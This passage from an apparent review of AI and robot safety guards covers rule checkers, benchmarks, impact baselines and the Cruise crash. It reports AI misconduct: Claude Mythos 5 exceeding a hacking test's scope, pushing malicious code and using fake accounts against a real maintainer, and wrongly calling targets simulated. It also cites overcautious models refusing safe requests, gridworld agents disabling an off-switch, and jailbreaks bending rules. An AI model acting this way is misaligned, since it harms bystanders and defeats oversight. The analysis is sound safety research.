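If the command is authorised, the program combines the conditions from the templates into a "task safety contract". Invariants must be true in every state, guards must be true just before a particular action, and abort conditions must never be true. For the coffee, an invariant might be that the cup is in the robot's grip or on a table. A guard might require the recipient to be an adult before the robot hands over the cup, and an abort condition might be that a child is within a metre of it.

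A planner then writes a plan, and the program works out the state after each step: where the robot is, what it is holding, which objects are hot, and how close people are. It checks these states against the contract using Z3, which determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. If repeated repairs don't produce a plan that satisfies the contract, SafeGate rejects the command. During execution, it checks the contract again before and after each action. Any violation stops the robot, and the planner can't restart it.

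Obi and colleagues tested the decision stage on 230 commands that experts had labelled safe, unsafe or ambiguous. They compared SafeGate with two language models working alone and with two guards that can't ask questions, RoboGuard and SELP. SELP translates the user's command into temporal logic and blocks actions that would make the command impossible to satisfy.

| Method | Safe commands authorised | Unsafe commands authorised | Ambiguous commands deferred |
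|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | – |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | – |

SafeGate was the only method that stopped every unsafe command without also holding up a large share of the safe ones. The language models alone also stopped every unsafe command, but they treated safe requests, like fetching a towel from a shelf, as doubtful. This is good evidence that breaking the question into smaller parts makes a model's judgement more selective.

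The last column shows that SafeGate asked for clarification in little more than a quarter of the cases where a command was ambiguous, although asking was the correct response. Obi and colleagues say that it could resolve some of the other cases by reasoning, but that this part needs more work. In a home, where nobody has written down who is allergic to what, asking may be the most useful thing a robot's guard can do.

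RoboGuard's 39 per cent is hard to compare with its much better earlier results, because Ravichandran and colleagues built it to check plans and Obi and colleagues used it to judge commands before any plan existed. The commands also involved many hazards that RoboGuard's three rules might not cover.

In a separate simulation, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous tasks and RoboGuard authorised 28 of them. The set contained no safe tasks, so a guard that refused everything would have scored as well as SafeGate. Obi and colleagues report only qualitative results for the contracts and the monitoring during execution, so we don't know how much protection those stages add. Those stages matter because the decision procedure authorises a command by default. If the language model overlooks a hazard, the contract won't contain a condition for it either.

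### Dangers that take several steps to develop

A guard that judges one action at a time will probably miss a gas burner left on, because the danger comes from the robot not turning it off afterwards.

*RoboSafe* describes a guard that checks both past and upcoming actions. At the start of a task, a model that interprets images and text reads the instruction and writes rules about the order of actions. A prerequisite requires one action to come before another, such as taking a fork out of the microwave before switching it on. An obligation requires an action to follow within a set number of steps, such as turning the stove off within two steps of turning it on. An adjacency rule requires the second action to follow immediately.

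The number of steps sets a deadline for each obligation, which a plain "eventually" would not do. The guard compares each proposed action with a record of recent ones. If the robot is about to break a rule, the guard inserts the missing action, and the robot returns to its original plan.

To check each action before the robot takes it, the guard keeps a memory of earlier situations, each with an explanation of why an action was or wasn't dangerous. It retrieves the three most relevant cases, giving 60 per cent of the weight to similarity between the actions and 40 per cent to similarity between the circumstances. The model uses these cases to write a short Python test, such as one that checks whether the robot is holding a knife, fork or hammer, and the program blocks the action if the test detects a risk. The memory starts with eight examples and grows as the robot works.

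The table shows averages for three kinds of household agent in a simulator. ThinkSafe is an earlier guard that uses a model to judge each action.

| | No guard | ThinkSafe | RoboSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous instructions carried out | 84.1% | 7.6% | 4.8% |
| Long tasks with a safe plan | 10.0% | 6.0% | 36.7% |
| Safe instructions carried out | 96.2% | 24.1% | 89.0% |

On single hazardous instructions, RoboSafe did slightly better than ThinkSafe and interfered far less with ordinary work. On long tasks, where order and timing matter, it more than tripled the share of safe plans, but nearly two thirds of the tasks still had no safe plan. Some of these failures may be due to the agents, which did poorly on long tasks with or without a guard. RoboSafe's eight starting examples came from a training portion of the same benchmark, which may have given it an advantage over guards with general-purpose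 rules.

RoboSafe derives its ordering rules from the user's instruction, so it loses some of the separation between rules and instruction that protects RoboGuard. A jailbroken instruction could in principle distort those rules. In tests with one kind of jailbreak, the agents carried out 5.2 per cent of hazardous instructions, hardly more than without the jailbreak, but those tests covered immediate dangers, not long tasks.

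A guard could also learn its rules from the robot's past mistakes. In *LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025), a second language model studies complete records of earlier attempts and writes temporal-logic rules that would have prevented the errors. Most of these rules prevent wasted effort. In the game Minecraft, for example, one rule stops the agent from making a wooden pickaxe when it already has one. Human experts still write the safety rules. That seems wise, because the program deletes a learned rule if the agent keeps running into it, and a safety rule is particularly necessary when the agent keeps trying to break it.

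### Instructions that are partly harmful

Most tests of these guards use short requests that are either harmful or harmless. Real instructions can be longer and combine the two. For example, someone might ask a robot to put the oven mitt on the counter and leave the oven on with its door open. Refusing the whole instruction is safe, but it leaves the harmless part undone.

In October 2026, Taheri and colleagues retested earlier guards on 97 long instructions, most of which combined legitimate actions with one harmful part. They counted an instruction as handled correctly only if the robot did every legitimate part and nothing harmful, or refused completely when there was no legitimate part. SafePlan, in the table below, is an earlier guard from the team behind SafeGate. RuleGraph is Taheri and colleagues' own system.

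| Method | Final plan does the harm | Handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 100% | 0% |
| One plan, revised after comments from a judge model | 14.4% | 18.6% |
| RoboGuard | 9.3% | 16.5% |
| SafePlan | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| RuleGraph | 0% | 83.5% |

The earlier methods handled only 16 to 20 per cent of the instructions correctly, but they weren't designed to separate an instruction into parts. On 70 wholly harmful requests, where refusing was always right, they scored between 83 and 94 per cent. The low scores therefore mostly reflect lost usefulness. The harm that got through is more worrying. Taheri and colleagues traced every harmful plan that RoboGuard accepted to a mistake in the rules its language model had written.

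The oven instruction produced one of these mistakes. RoboGuard's second model wrote a formula meaning "always not (switch off the oven)". The formula should have forbidden leaving the oven on, but it forbade turning it off. The plan left the oven on with the door open, which satisfied the formula, so the automaton accepted it.

Another instruction involved moving a carbon monoxide detector away from its power outlet. The model wrote a rule against switching the detector off but none against unplugging it. It also wrote a rule that the detector must end up on a closet shelf, which turned part of the harmful request into a safety requirement. The shelf rule is hard to explain if the model saw only the general rules and the map, as RoboGuard's design requires.

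Neither case contradicts the theorem, which guarantees only that an accepted plan satisfies the specification. Logic can't establish that the rules in the specification forbid the right things. When engineers write the rules by hand, they can review them before the robot goes on sale. RoboGuard generates new rules while the robot is working, so a reversed rule can take effect before anyone has read it.

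RuleGraph tries to catch such errors by checking at several points. It starts from six general principles covering privacy, property, physical harm, hazardous conditions, careful handling and clear exits. A language model turns these into conditional rules for the objects in the building, without seeing the instruction. RuleGraph then splits the instruction into parts and judges each one in the context of the whole. It also looks for parts that are harmless alone but dangerous together, and removes as few as it can to prevent the combination. The remaining parts define a safe goal.

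The planner next writes a separate plan for each relevant rule. A simulator checks that each plan is physically possible, and a judge model decides whether it obeys its rule. RuleGraph then merges the plans in pairs, checking each merged plan against the rules of both, until one plan is left. When Taheri and colleagues instead checked a single plan against all the rules at once, correct handling fell from 83.5 to 67.0 per cent, and 2.1 per cent of the plans caused the harm.

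The judge doesn't receive the planner's explanation of why its plan is safe, so a persuasive argument for a dangerous plan can't affect the verdict.

RuleGraph has the best results of these systems, but its designers built the test set to expose the weakness they had set out to fix. Finding no harmful plans in 97 trials is also compatible with a true rate of 3 or 4 per cent. Taheri and colleagues don't claim that RuleGraph can stop every attack. It lacks RoboGuard's guarantee that the plan obeys the written rules, because its rules are in ordinary language and another language model decides whether a plan obeys them. RuleGraph also needs many more calls to a model, because each plan goes through up to seven rounds of writing and judging, while RoboGuard makes one call for each check.

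### Robot constitutions and the ASIMOV benchmark

Other researchers leave out the logic and put the rules in the model's prompt. Pierre Sermanet and colleagues call such a set of rules a robot constitution. According to Taheri and colleagues, Sermanet's group generates the rules automatically from real-world data. To improve a rule, a language model proposes a situation where following it would go wrong, and the rule is then rewritten to cover that case. The robot's model receives the finished constitution and must determine whether an instruction would break it.

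Sermanet and colleagues also created the ASIMOV benchmark, in which people have labelled instructions as desirable or undesirable and researchers measure how often a model's judgements match theirs. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, introduced the second version, which tests common-sense knowledge of physical safety, such as whether a model recognises that a box may be too heavy to lift or that nobody should hand a child a hot cup of coffee.

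Google DeepMind announced a further version, ASIMOV-Agentic, in July 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, explains that it tests whether a model directing a robot refuses unsafe calls to the robot's tools, can predict that a task is impossible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. These abilities are closer to what a decision-time check needs than agreement with labels is. The announcement gives no scores for the benchmark.

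Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports significant gains for the new model on two other safety benchmarks. One tests whether a model follows safety instructions, and the other tests whether it detects people nearby. These gains are relative to an earlier model, so a buyer would still need to know how often the new one fails to detect a person.

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* doesn't ask anyone to rely on the model alone. It compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese and says, "No single slice is a perfect barrier." It also warns that the model's ability to stop a robot when people are near is not a guaranteed, safety-rated system. The separation standards for factory robots are therefore still needed.

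### Models that recognise harm and cause it anyway

Designers may still need a separate guard even if the acting model knows a lot about danger. The RoboGuard experiments give some support for trusting the model to avoid harm, since the unguarded planner carried out only 1.3 per cent of harmful requests made in plain words. But in a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the worst behaviour occurred without any disguised request.

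In July 2026, AISI was testing how well Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could hack by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that such tests were deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the model had gone beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

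In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who had no part in the test, into accepting it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) examines why this happened and reports that no harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the test in simulation. They observed what Mythos 5 did and asked it directly about the scope of the task. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. It also frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. These problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results.

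The conditions were unusual because the task was to break into a network, and a model has more reason to suspect a simulation in a hacking test than in somebody's kitchen. That suspicion can't fully explain the attacks, because AISI found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell whether they would be as careful in ordinary use.

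The finding means that a model's answers to questions about harm are poor evidence of how it will act. A high score on a benchmark like the original ASIMOV shows that a model can recognise an undesirable instruction, but Mythos 5 attacked even though it could often recognise the harm.

One possible remedy is to ask the model separately, before every action, whether the action would hurt someone, and have ordinary software block it if the answer is yes. AISI's results give this some support, since the separate answers were often right. But a model that gives bad reasons for treating its targets as not real may sometimes give the same reasons when asked separately. Using a different model as the guard would help only if it didn't make the same mistake, and Järviniemi and colleagues found similar failures in models from different providers. In RoboGuard's experiments, the planner and the guard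 both used GPT-4o.

The guard should therefore base its verdict on the proposed action and on evidence that the acting model can't alter. RuleGraph's judge already doesn't use the planner's explanation. Other guards have reason to do the same, because Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. For example, a guard could look up whether an account belongs to the test network instead of relying on the acting model's explanation.

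AISI has since strengthened the barriers around its tests, on the principle that the environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. A filter on a household robot's motion or a gas valve with its own timer can provide similar protection. Neither would depend on the language model's output about the people in the room.

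## What a plan's effects should be compared with

A check for side effects needs a baseline, meaning a state or course of events to compare with the plan's results. For example, a robot that leaves a kitchen with the oven burning has done something dangerous if it lit the oven, but has at most failed to help if somebody else lit it before the robot came in. The kitchen looks the same in both cases, so a check that inspects only the final state can't distinguish them.

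All six approaches involve choosing what to compare a plan's effects with, though some leave the choice implicit. Weld and Etzioni's constraints protect only what was true at the start. The designer of a safety filter has to decide whether a collision counts against a stationary robot when a child walks into it. When a language model writes the rule "never leave the oven on", somebody must decide whether it covers an oven that someone other than the agent turned on.

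Let s₀ be the starting state, sₜ the state after t steps, and I(s) the state one step after s if the agent does nothing. The main candidates are:

| Baseline | What it consists of | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | s₀, the world as the agent found it | Weld and Etzioni's constraints |
| Never acted | I applied t times to s₀, the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start | The future-task bonus |
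| Stepwise | I(sₜ₋₁), the world if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action | Attainable utility preservation |
| Reference policy | What would have followed from some other way of acting, such as clinical guidelines | Counterfactual harm, bystander disempowerment |
| Default level | A level of well-being that the person could expect | The definition of harm by Beckers and colleagues |

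"Doing nothing" can mean that the agent stays still or that nobody ever switched it on. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent can affect its surroundings just by being there. For example, a robot standing still in a doorway blocks people who could have walked through if nobody had ever switched it on.

### A vase on a conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues (2018) devised a test in which a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off, and the episode lasts 20 steps. Suppose the belt also carries an old bowl that its owner is throwing away.

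If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to rescue the bowl too, just as the restaurant agent had a reason to take the customer's sushi. Krakovna and colleagues call it interference when an agent stops changes that people or natural processes cause.

The never-acted baseline removes that incentive, since the bowl would have smashed without the agent. But the vase would have smashed too, so saving it counts as a difference from the baseline. Suppose the agent loses 2 points for every step in which the world differs from the baseline. If it rescues the vase on the first step and then leaves it alone, it loses points on all 20 steps and ends with 10. If it rescues the vase, collects its reward and then puts the vase back, so that the vase is in pieces from the sixth step on, it loses points on only five steps and ends with 40. Undoing the rescue in this way is called offsetting.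 *Low impact agency* (2023) adds that an agent under such a penalty should reverse its actions as far as possible, whatever harm the reversal does.

Under the stepwise baseline, the agent loses 2 points for lifting the vase off and would lose points again for putting it back, so it leaves the vase off and ends with 48 points.

The stepwise baseline has trouble with delayed effects. Suppose an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt. One step later the vase is still whole, and by the time it falls off and breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the agent is never penalized. The usual remedy is to predict what would happen if the agent took its latest action and then did nothing, and to compare that with what would happen if it skipped that action and did nothing afterward.

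Krakovna and colleagues (2020) showed that the stepwise baseline can leave an agent with no reason to prevent harm it has set in motion. In their example, a robot opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase in the hall unless the robot closes the door behind it. The robot is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. From then on, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the robot has no reason to prevent it. Krakovna's post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) gives a more serious example. Once a car has accelerated, it will run a red light and hit a pedestrian if it does nothing. The stepwise baseline gives the car no reason to brake, and would probably penalise it for braking.

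| Baseline | The bowl its owner is throwing away | The vase the agent has rescued | The vase in the hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes it off the belt | Leaves it safe | Closes the door |
| Never acted | Leaves it | Puts it back on the belt | Closes the door |
| Stepwise, with predictions | Leaves it | Leaves it safe | Leaves the door open |

Closing the door and putting the vase back both undo something the agent did. The agent should close the door, because it opened the door only to get to the shop, but it should not put the vase back, because saving the vase was its goal. None of these three baselines contains information about whether an effect was the agent's goal or only a means to it.

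### Tests of the baselines in gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues (2018) trained a simple learning agent in small grids with different combinations of baseline and penalty. They measured departure from the baseline in three ways: relative reachability, attainable utility, and "unreachability", which reflects only how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. Some versions counted only losses, while others also counted gains.

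| Test | Starting state | Never acted | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi that a customer is about to eat | Relative reachability and attainable utility took it away | No fault | No fault |
| Vase on the belt | No fault | Five of eight versions put it back; one sometimes did | No fault |
| Box in the way | Unreachability pushed it into a corner | Unreachability pushed it into a corner | Unreachability pushed it into a corner |
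| Off-switch | No fault | Relative reachability and attainable utility disabled it if they counted only losses | Not tested |

Interference and offsetting depended mainly on the baseline, while the fault with the box depended only on the measure. Unreachability passed the sushi test only because the belt moves whatever the agent does, so the starting state is always out of reach and the penalty is always at its maximum. In the vase test, the two versions that reliably avoided offsetting gave no penalty for changes the agent could reverse, so it had no reason to undo them.

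For each combination, the researchers tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer wanted. A failure is good evidence against a combination, because none of the eight weights prevented it. A pass is weaker evidence in a combination's favor, because a designer outside the laboratory has no such measure to tune against, and these agents also had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing.

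The 2018 paper favoured the stepwise baseline, and Tong and colleagues still chose it in 2025, because it avoids penalising the agent repeatedly for one action. But Krakovna and colleagues recommended the never-acted baseline in 2020 because of the door example. They would prevent bad offsetting by giving the agent a task reward in every state where the vase is intact. In the example above, a reward of 3 points a step would outweigh the 2-point penalty. Krakovna also suggests restarting the comparison whenever the agent earns a reward. If the comparison restarted after the rescue, doing nothing would keep the vase safe, so the agent would no longer gain by returning it to the belt. This works only if rewards are rare and mark real success.

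Lindner and colleagues object to rewarding the agent in every state where the task is done, for three reasons. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore the side effects of keeping the task done. Many tasks, such as running a factory, are never finished. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes has a reason to avoid being switched off.

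Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what. The agent would leave alone anything that follows from reaching its goal and could undo its other effects. An agent that had rescued a vase wouldn't break it afterward, because the vase's survival follows from the rescue. An agent that had opened a door on its way to the shop could still close it, because the open door doesn't follow from reaching the shop. But somebody has to supply the graph, and the researchers don't know how to extend the idea to tasks without a single goal state.

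Random events make this comparison harder. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) imagine a person who comes into the room one time in ten and knocks over a vase. The agent should let that happen when the person comes in, and should not break the vase itself the other nine times. It therefore needs to know what would have happened this time without it. A simulator can replay the same random events without the agent, but the researchers don't know how to do this outside a simulator. *SafeLife 1.0* instead compares the whole range of outcomes with and without the agent. That is practical for scoring an agent in a simulator, but an agent that kept the person out and broke the vase itself one time in ten could get a perfect score.

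### When doing nothing is dangerous

When an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing means letting go of the steering wheel, so the stepwise baseline is always a crash (Krakovna et al., 2018). The agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee all over the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. The never-acted baseline has the same problem if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving.

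Schimpf and Fluri describe an extreme case. If the world without the agent ends in disaster, no future task is possible there, so the future-task bonus is zero whatever the agent does. If a house fire would also have destroyed the neighbour's garden, a robot sent to put out the fire would lose no bonus by wrecking the garden on the way. They argued this from the algorithm and didn't test it.

Researchers disagree about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues say it should be a safe policy, one that harms neither the agent nor its surroundings. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) say it should describe what happens by default, even if that is bad, because it is meant to filter out events the agent didn't cause. The second view makes sense for a robot entering a room where events would continue without it, but much less sense for a driver, because a car has no default course independent of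 its driver.

A better baseline for driving would be "follow the road", but Krakovna and colleagues (2018) concede that such a policy is hard to define independently of the task. Lindner and colleagues add that experts can sometimes write a safe policy by hand, but this takes time and isn't always feasible. They consider the problem unsolved for any task that needs continuous control.

### Harm that would have happened anyway

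A comparison with inaction can also excuse an agent that hurts people. Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone that tries to bomb a rebel camp and hits the refugee camp beside it. The rebels were about to kill all the refugees, so the refugees would have died even if the drone had done nothing. Most people would still say the drone harmed them.

Beckers and colleagues reach this verdict by holding fixed the fact that the rebels did not attack. Richens and colleagues reach it by leaving out how the agent's action affects what others do next. An agent planning ahead needs an adjustment like these, because otherwise a robot could justify taking a person's wallet by predicting that a thief would soon have taken it.

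But the adjustment isn't always right. Richens and colleagues compare two cases:

- Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2.
- Alice can't stop Eve from torturing Bob to death, so she shoots him to spare him the pain.

Most people would say that Alice harmed Bob in the theft case but not in the shooting case. The two cases have the same causal model with different labels. To get both verdicts, Richens and colleagues leave out Eve's response to the theft and include her response to the shooting. No formula that uses only the causal model and Bob's utilities could give the two cases different verdicts, so a person has to decide which comparison is morally relevant.

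### Failing to help

Whether leaving no tip harms a waiter depends on local custom. Harm can also depend on obligations. Alice doesn't harm Bob by keeping her golf clubs, but she does harm him if she is a shop clerk keeping clubs he has already paid for.

People can also disagree about the baseline for medical AI. Beckers and colleagues describe a system that is better overall than human doctors at finding brain tumours. It misses a tumour that a human would probably have found, and the patient dies. The family compares this outcome with a human diagnosis. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with outcomes that were possible under that policy.

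Impact measures do not account for obligations. Vika says that a person's death is not part of an agent's impact if the person would have died even if nobody had deployed the agent. This is reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner, but not for a robot that parents have left in charge of a toddler, because the parents expect it to step in when the child reaches for a hot pan.

The assistant that left a bystander boxed into a corner made them no worse off than if it had done nothing. Yang and colleagues count this as disempowerment because they compare the assistant with one that acts at random, which would sometimes have moved the box. The random baseline can also be too lenient. A random assistant that can freeze people will sometimes do so, so a trained assistant could score better than the baseline and still leave the bystander worse off than if nobody had switched it on.

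### One baseline or many

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use the same baseline for every task, the value people could expect if nobody deployed the agent. An agent that achieves less than this is detrimental. Breaking a vase can be enough to make an agent detrimental, so they measure severity with a second reference point, the value of a simple course of events unrelated to what people want. If the world is worth 100 without the agent and 0 on the unrelated course, an agent that leaves it at 99.9 has done a thousandth of the possible damage, while one that leaves it at 10 has undone most of what people had built up.

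This avoids offsetting, because a rescued vase adds value and the agent gains nothing by breaking it. But Marklund and colleagues define value by the designer's true preferences and assume the designer could write them down given enough time, whereas impact measures were meant for designers who can't.

A general baseline would have to leave the sushi alone, keep the rescued vase safe, close the front door and count the coffee spilled on a winding road, without anyone adjusting it for the task. None of the baselines above does all four. Whether one could work for objects is still open, because a method that could identify the intended effects of any task would remove much of the difficulty with the vase and the door. For harm to people, the theft and the shooting are strong evidence that no single baseline is enough. Richens and colleagues accept this and compare choosing a default to choosing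 a control group in a drug trial, which the researcher has to do for each trial.

Choosing a baseline for each task requires some of the human judgement that impact measures were supposed to make unnecessary. A designer who specifies "follow the road" as the baseline for cars makes one decision that covers spilled coffee, a frightened dog and many other effects that nobody has listed.

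## Whether the agent's model contains the effects it must check

A car that uses "follow the road" as its baseline will count the spilled coffee only if its world model includes the coffee. The other checks also depend on a model. A shield's proof covers only the moves its abstraction allows, a barrier function protects people only from collisions with obstacles the robot has mapped, and an impact measure adds up only changes between states the agent can tell apart. Any proof about a plan applies to the agent's model of the world, so all six approaches are open to the objection that the model may be wrong.

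Suppose an agent carries out a plan. Let B(model) be every course of events that its model allows, and B(world) every course of events that could really follow. A check shows that nothing in B(model) breaks the specification. That result carries over to the real world if

B(world) ⊆ B(model)

which means that the model allows for everything that can really happen. As with a shield's abstraction, the model can be too pessimistic as long as it leaves nothing out. No proof inside the model can show that it leaves nothing out, so somebody has to find that out by looking at the world.

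Saisubramanian and colleagues use the example of a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it. The robot's check could miss this for three different reasons:

| Failure | What goes wrong with the rug |
|---|---|
| The model leaves out the effect | It has no fact for whether the rug is clean |
| The model predicts the effect wrongly | It has such a fact, but predicts that boxes leave no marks |
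| The agent misperceives the present state | It predicts that boxes dirty rugs, but the camera has mistaken this rug for bare floor |

### Effects the model leaves out

If the agent's model doesn't record whether the rug is clean, a room with a clean rug and a room with a dirty one are the same state in the model. Relative reachability therefore assigns no penalty for dirtying the rug, and raising the penalty weight λ doesn't help. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that attainable utility and the future-task bonus also assume that the agent's state description captures such changes.

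Designers may leave effects out of an agent's model for three reasons. Side effects are hard to identify in advance, the agent may be used in a different setting from the one where it was tested, and people object to different effects. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea sucked up the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. Designers who expected everyone to sleep in beds had little reason to test for that. Missing knowledge can also make an agent too cautious. Self-driving cars in Boston stopped for seagulls that wouldn't move, because the software didn't include the fact that a car can startle a bird by edging forward.

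Their classification of side effects has seven properties, and several of them, including frequency and chance, affect whether testing will expose a gap in the model. Dirtying a rug may be rare across all customers but happen daily in a house that is mostly carpeted. Chance matters because an action may cause a side effect only some of the time. If a robot slips on one push in 20 and scratches the wall in a fifth of those slips, it scratches the wall once in 100 pushes on average, and a test of 50 pushes has about a 60 per cent chance of showing no scratch.

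A side effect's severity also affects whether the model includes it, because designers test most thoroughly for catastrophes. Saisubramanian and colleagues conjecture that many side effects cause significant harm, but not enough for a company to withdraw the product.

### Models learned from data

When engineers write a planning model by hand, they usually write the goal too, so whoever sets the goal knows which facts the model contains. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise warn that when a program learns the model from data, the person who sets the goal may not know which facts exist or what they refer to, such as how small an object must be to count as "small". People may also expect the planner to fill in an incomplete goal with common sense, as another person would.

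A learned model can also be wrong about what actions do. If the model shows a side effect as impossible, the user has no reason to forbid it. Even if the user does forbid it, a plan that avoids the effect in the model could still cause it in the real world.

In Klassen and colleagues' example of the truck that leaks oil on its way to a factory, the planner could protect the beaver and the raccoon because people had written the oil, its cause and its consequences into the model. If a program had instead learned the model from recordings of a truck that didn't leak, the goal-preserving planner would send the truck straight to the factory and find a clear path for each animal. It would count all three of the animals' goals as preserved, with a penalty of 0, even though the oil would actually block all three.

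Searching through many plans can make such errors worse. If a model predicts the oil correctly on nine routes but misses it on the tenth, a planner that minimises side effects will choose the tenth because it looks cleanest.

General-purpose learned models also have an advantage, because they may include thousands of facts that the user never thought about, such as whether a vase is intact. A planner could then notice side effects that the goal doesn't mention. Klassen and colleagues therefore want model-learning programs to learn more of an action's effects than any one goal requires. They also suggest monitoring side effects while the plan runs, and they discuss showing the user several different plans. A user who knows that the truck leaks oil could reject the direct route even if the model doesn't include oil, though choosing between plans takes effort.

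### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

An agent with correct rules about what its actions do will still make wrong predictions if it is mistaken about the current situation. For example, on 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street during a manoeuvre intended to make the car safer.

Cruise (2024) released a report it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the two into one timeline:

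| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | The pedestrian enters the taxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The taxi's software commands braking and steering because something is occupying the road |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software classifies this as a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
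| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
| 5.8 | The software detects a mismatch in wheel rotation and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

To decide where the impact had occurred, the software used its record of nearby objects from just before the collision. At that moment the pedestrian was lying so close to the car that its laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car. It would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but its response to a side impact was to pull over to the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but its map misplaced the lane's edge, so the software didn't accept the spot as a place to stop.

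Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known that some impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating. The recall notice from NHTSA, the road safety regulator, *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023), covered 950 units and describes the defect as a collision detection system that could wrongly make a car pull over after a crash.

The accounts differ on whether the taxi could have avoided hitting the pedestrian. Exponent says in its summary that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. Koopman, citing a later page of the same analysis, says that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have avoided contact. They agree that the taxi should not have moved again after it stopped.

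Exponent identified no broken hardware or malfunctioning software. The industry calls the aim of such a pullover a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman notes that the term only means a stable stop, which need not be the least risky option. Leaving the traffic lane is a sensible response to a side scrape, but it was about the worst thing the taxi could do with a person underneath. Proving that the pullover path was clear of other road users wouldn't have helped, for the same reason that a verified fail-safe manoeuvre can fail if the program is wrong about where people are.

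The taxi had evidence that something was wrong. It had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute before losing her, and one of its cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout the dragging. The software briefly detected the legs but didn't classify or track them. Koopman argues that a car that has probably just hit someone and lost track of them should at least need a remote operator's permission to move. The taxi moved again a twentieth of a second after it stopped, before any operator could assess the situation.

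Waiting can also cause harm, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can block an ambulance or cause another crash. Cruise's cars had already caused friction with the city by obstructing emergency services and traffic. But a designer can weigh those harms only if the software represents its uncertainty about where the pedestrian is. After Cruise's software recorded a side impact, its later decision did not account for the possibility that she was under the car.

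### Asking the user

People can often supply information that an agent's model lacks. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the features of a room into those the robot may change, those it must leave alone and those it has no instructions about. The robot also leaves the third group alone unless the user says it may change them. Asking about every feature in that group would be tedious, so the robot works out which questions could affect its plan.

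In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The fastest route crosses a clean carpet, while slower routes go through a door and past some boxes, which may contain something fragile. The program first plans as if it could change anything, and finds the carpet route. It then forbids dirtying the carpet, plans again, and finds a route that moves a box. By repeating this, it finds every feature that some best plan would change. None of these plans involves a third box or an outside door, so the robot never needs to ask about them.

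If the robot may interrupt the user only once, it chooses the question with the smallest maximum regret:

regret(q) = the largest possible value of u(q′, C) − u(q, C)

Here C is the set of changes the user would in fact allow, q′ is any other question of the same size, and u is the value of the best plan the robot could safely follow after hearing the answer. Suppose the user has already allowed the robot to open the inside door, which gives it a slow route worth 4 points. Crossing the carpet would be worth 10, moving the first box 8 and moving the second box 7. The robot may ask about one of these:

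| Question about | Worst case | Best plan after another question | Best plan after this question | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | The user would allow only the first box to be moved | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| First box | The user would allow only the carpet to be dirtied | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Second box | The user would allow only the carpet to be dirtied | 10 | 4 | 6 |

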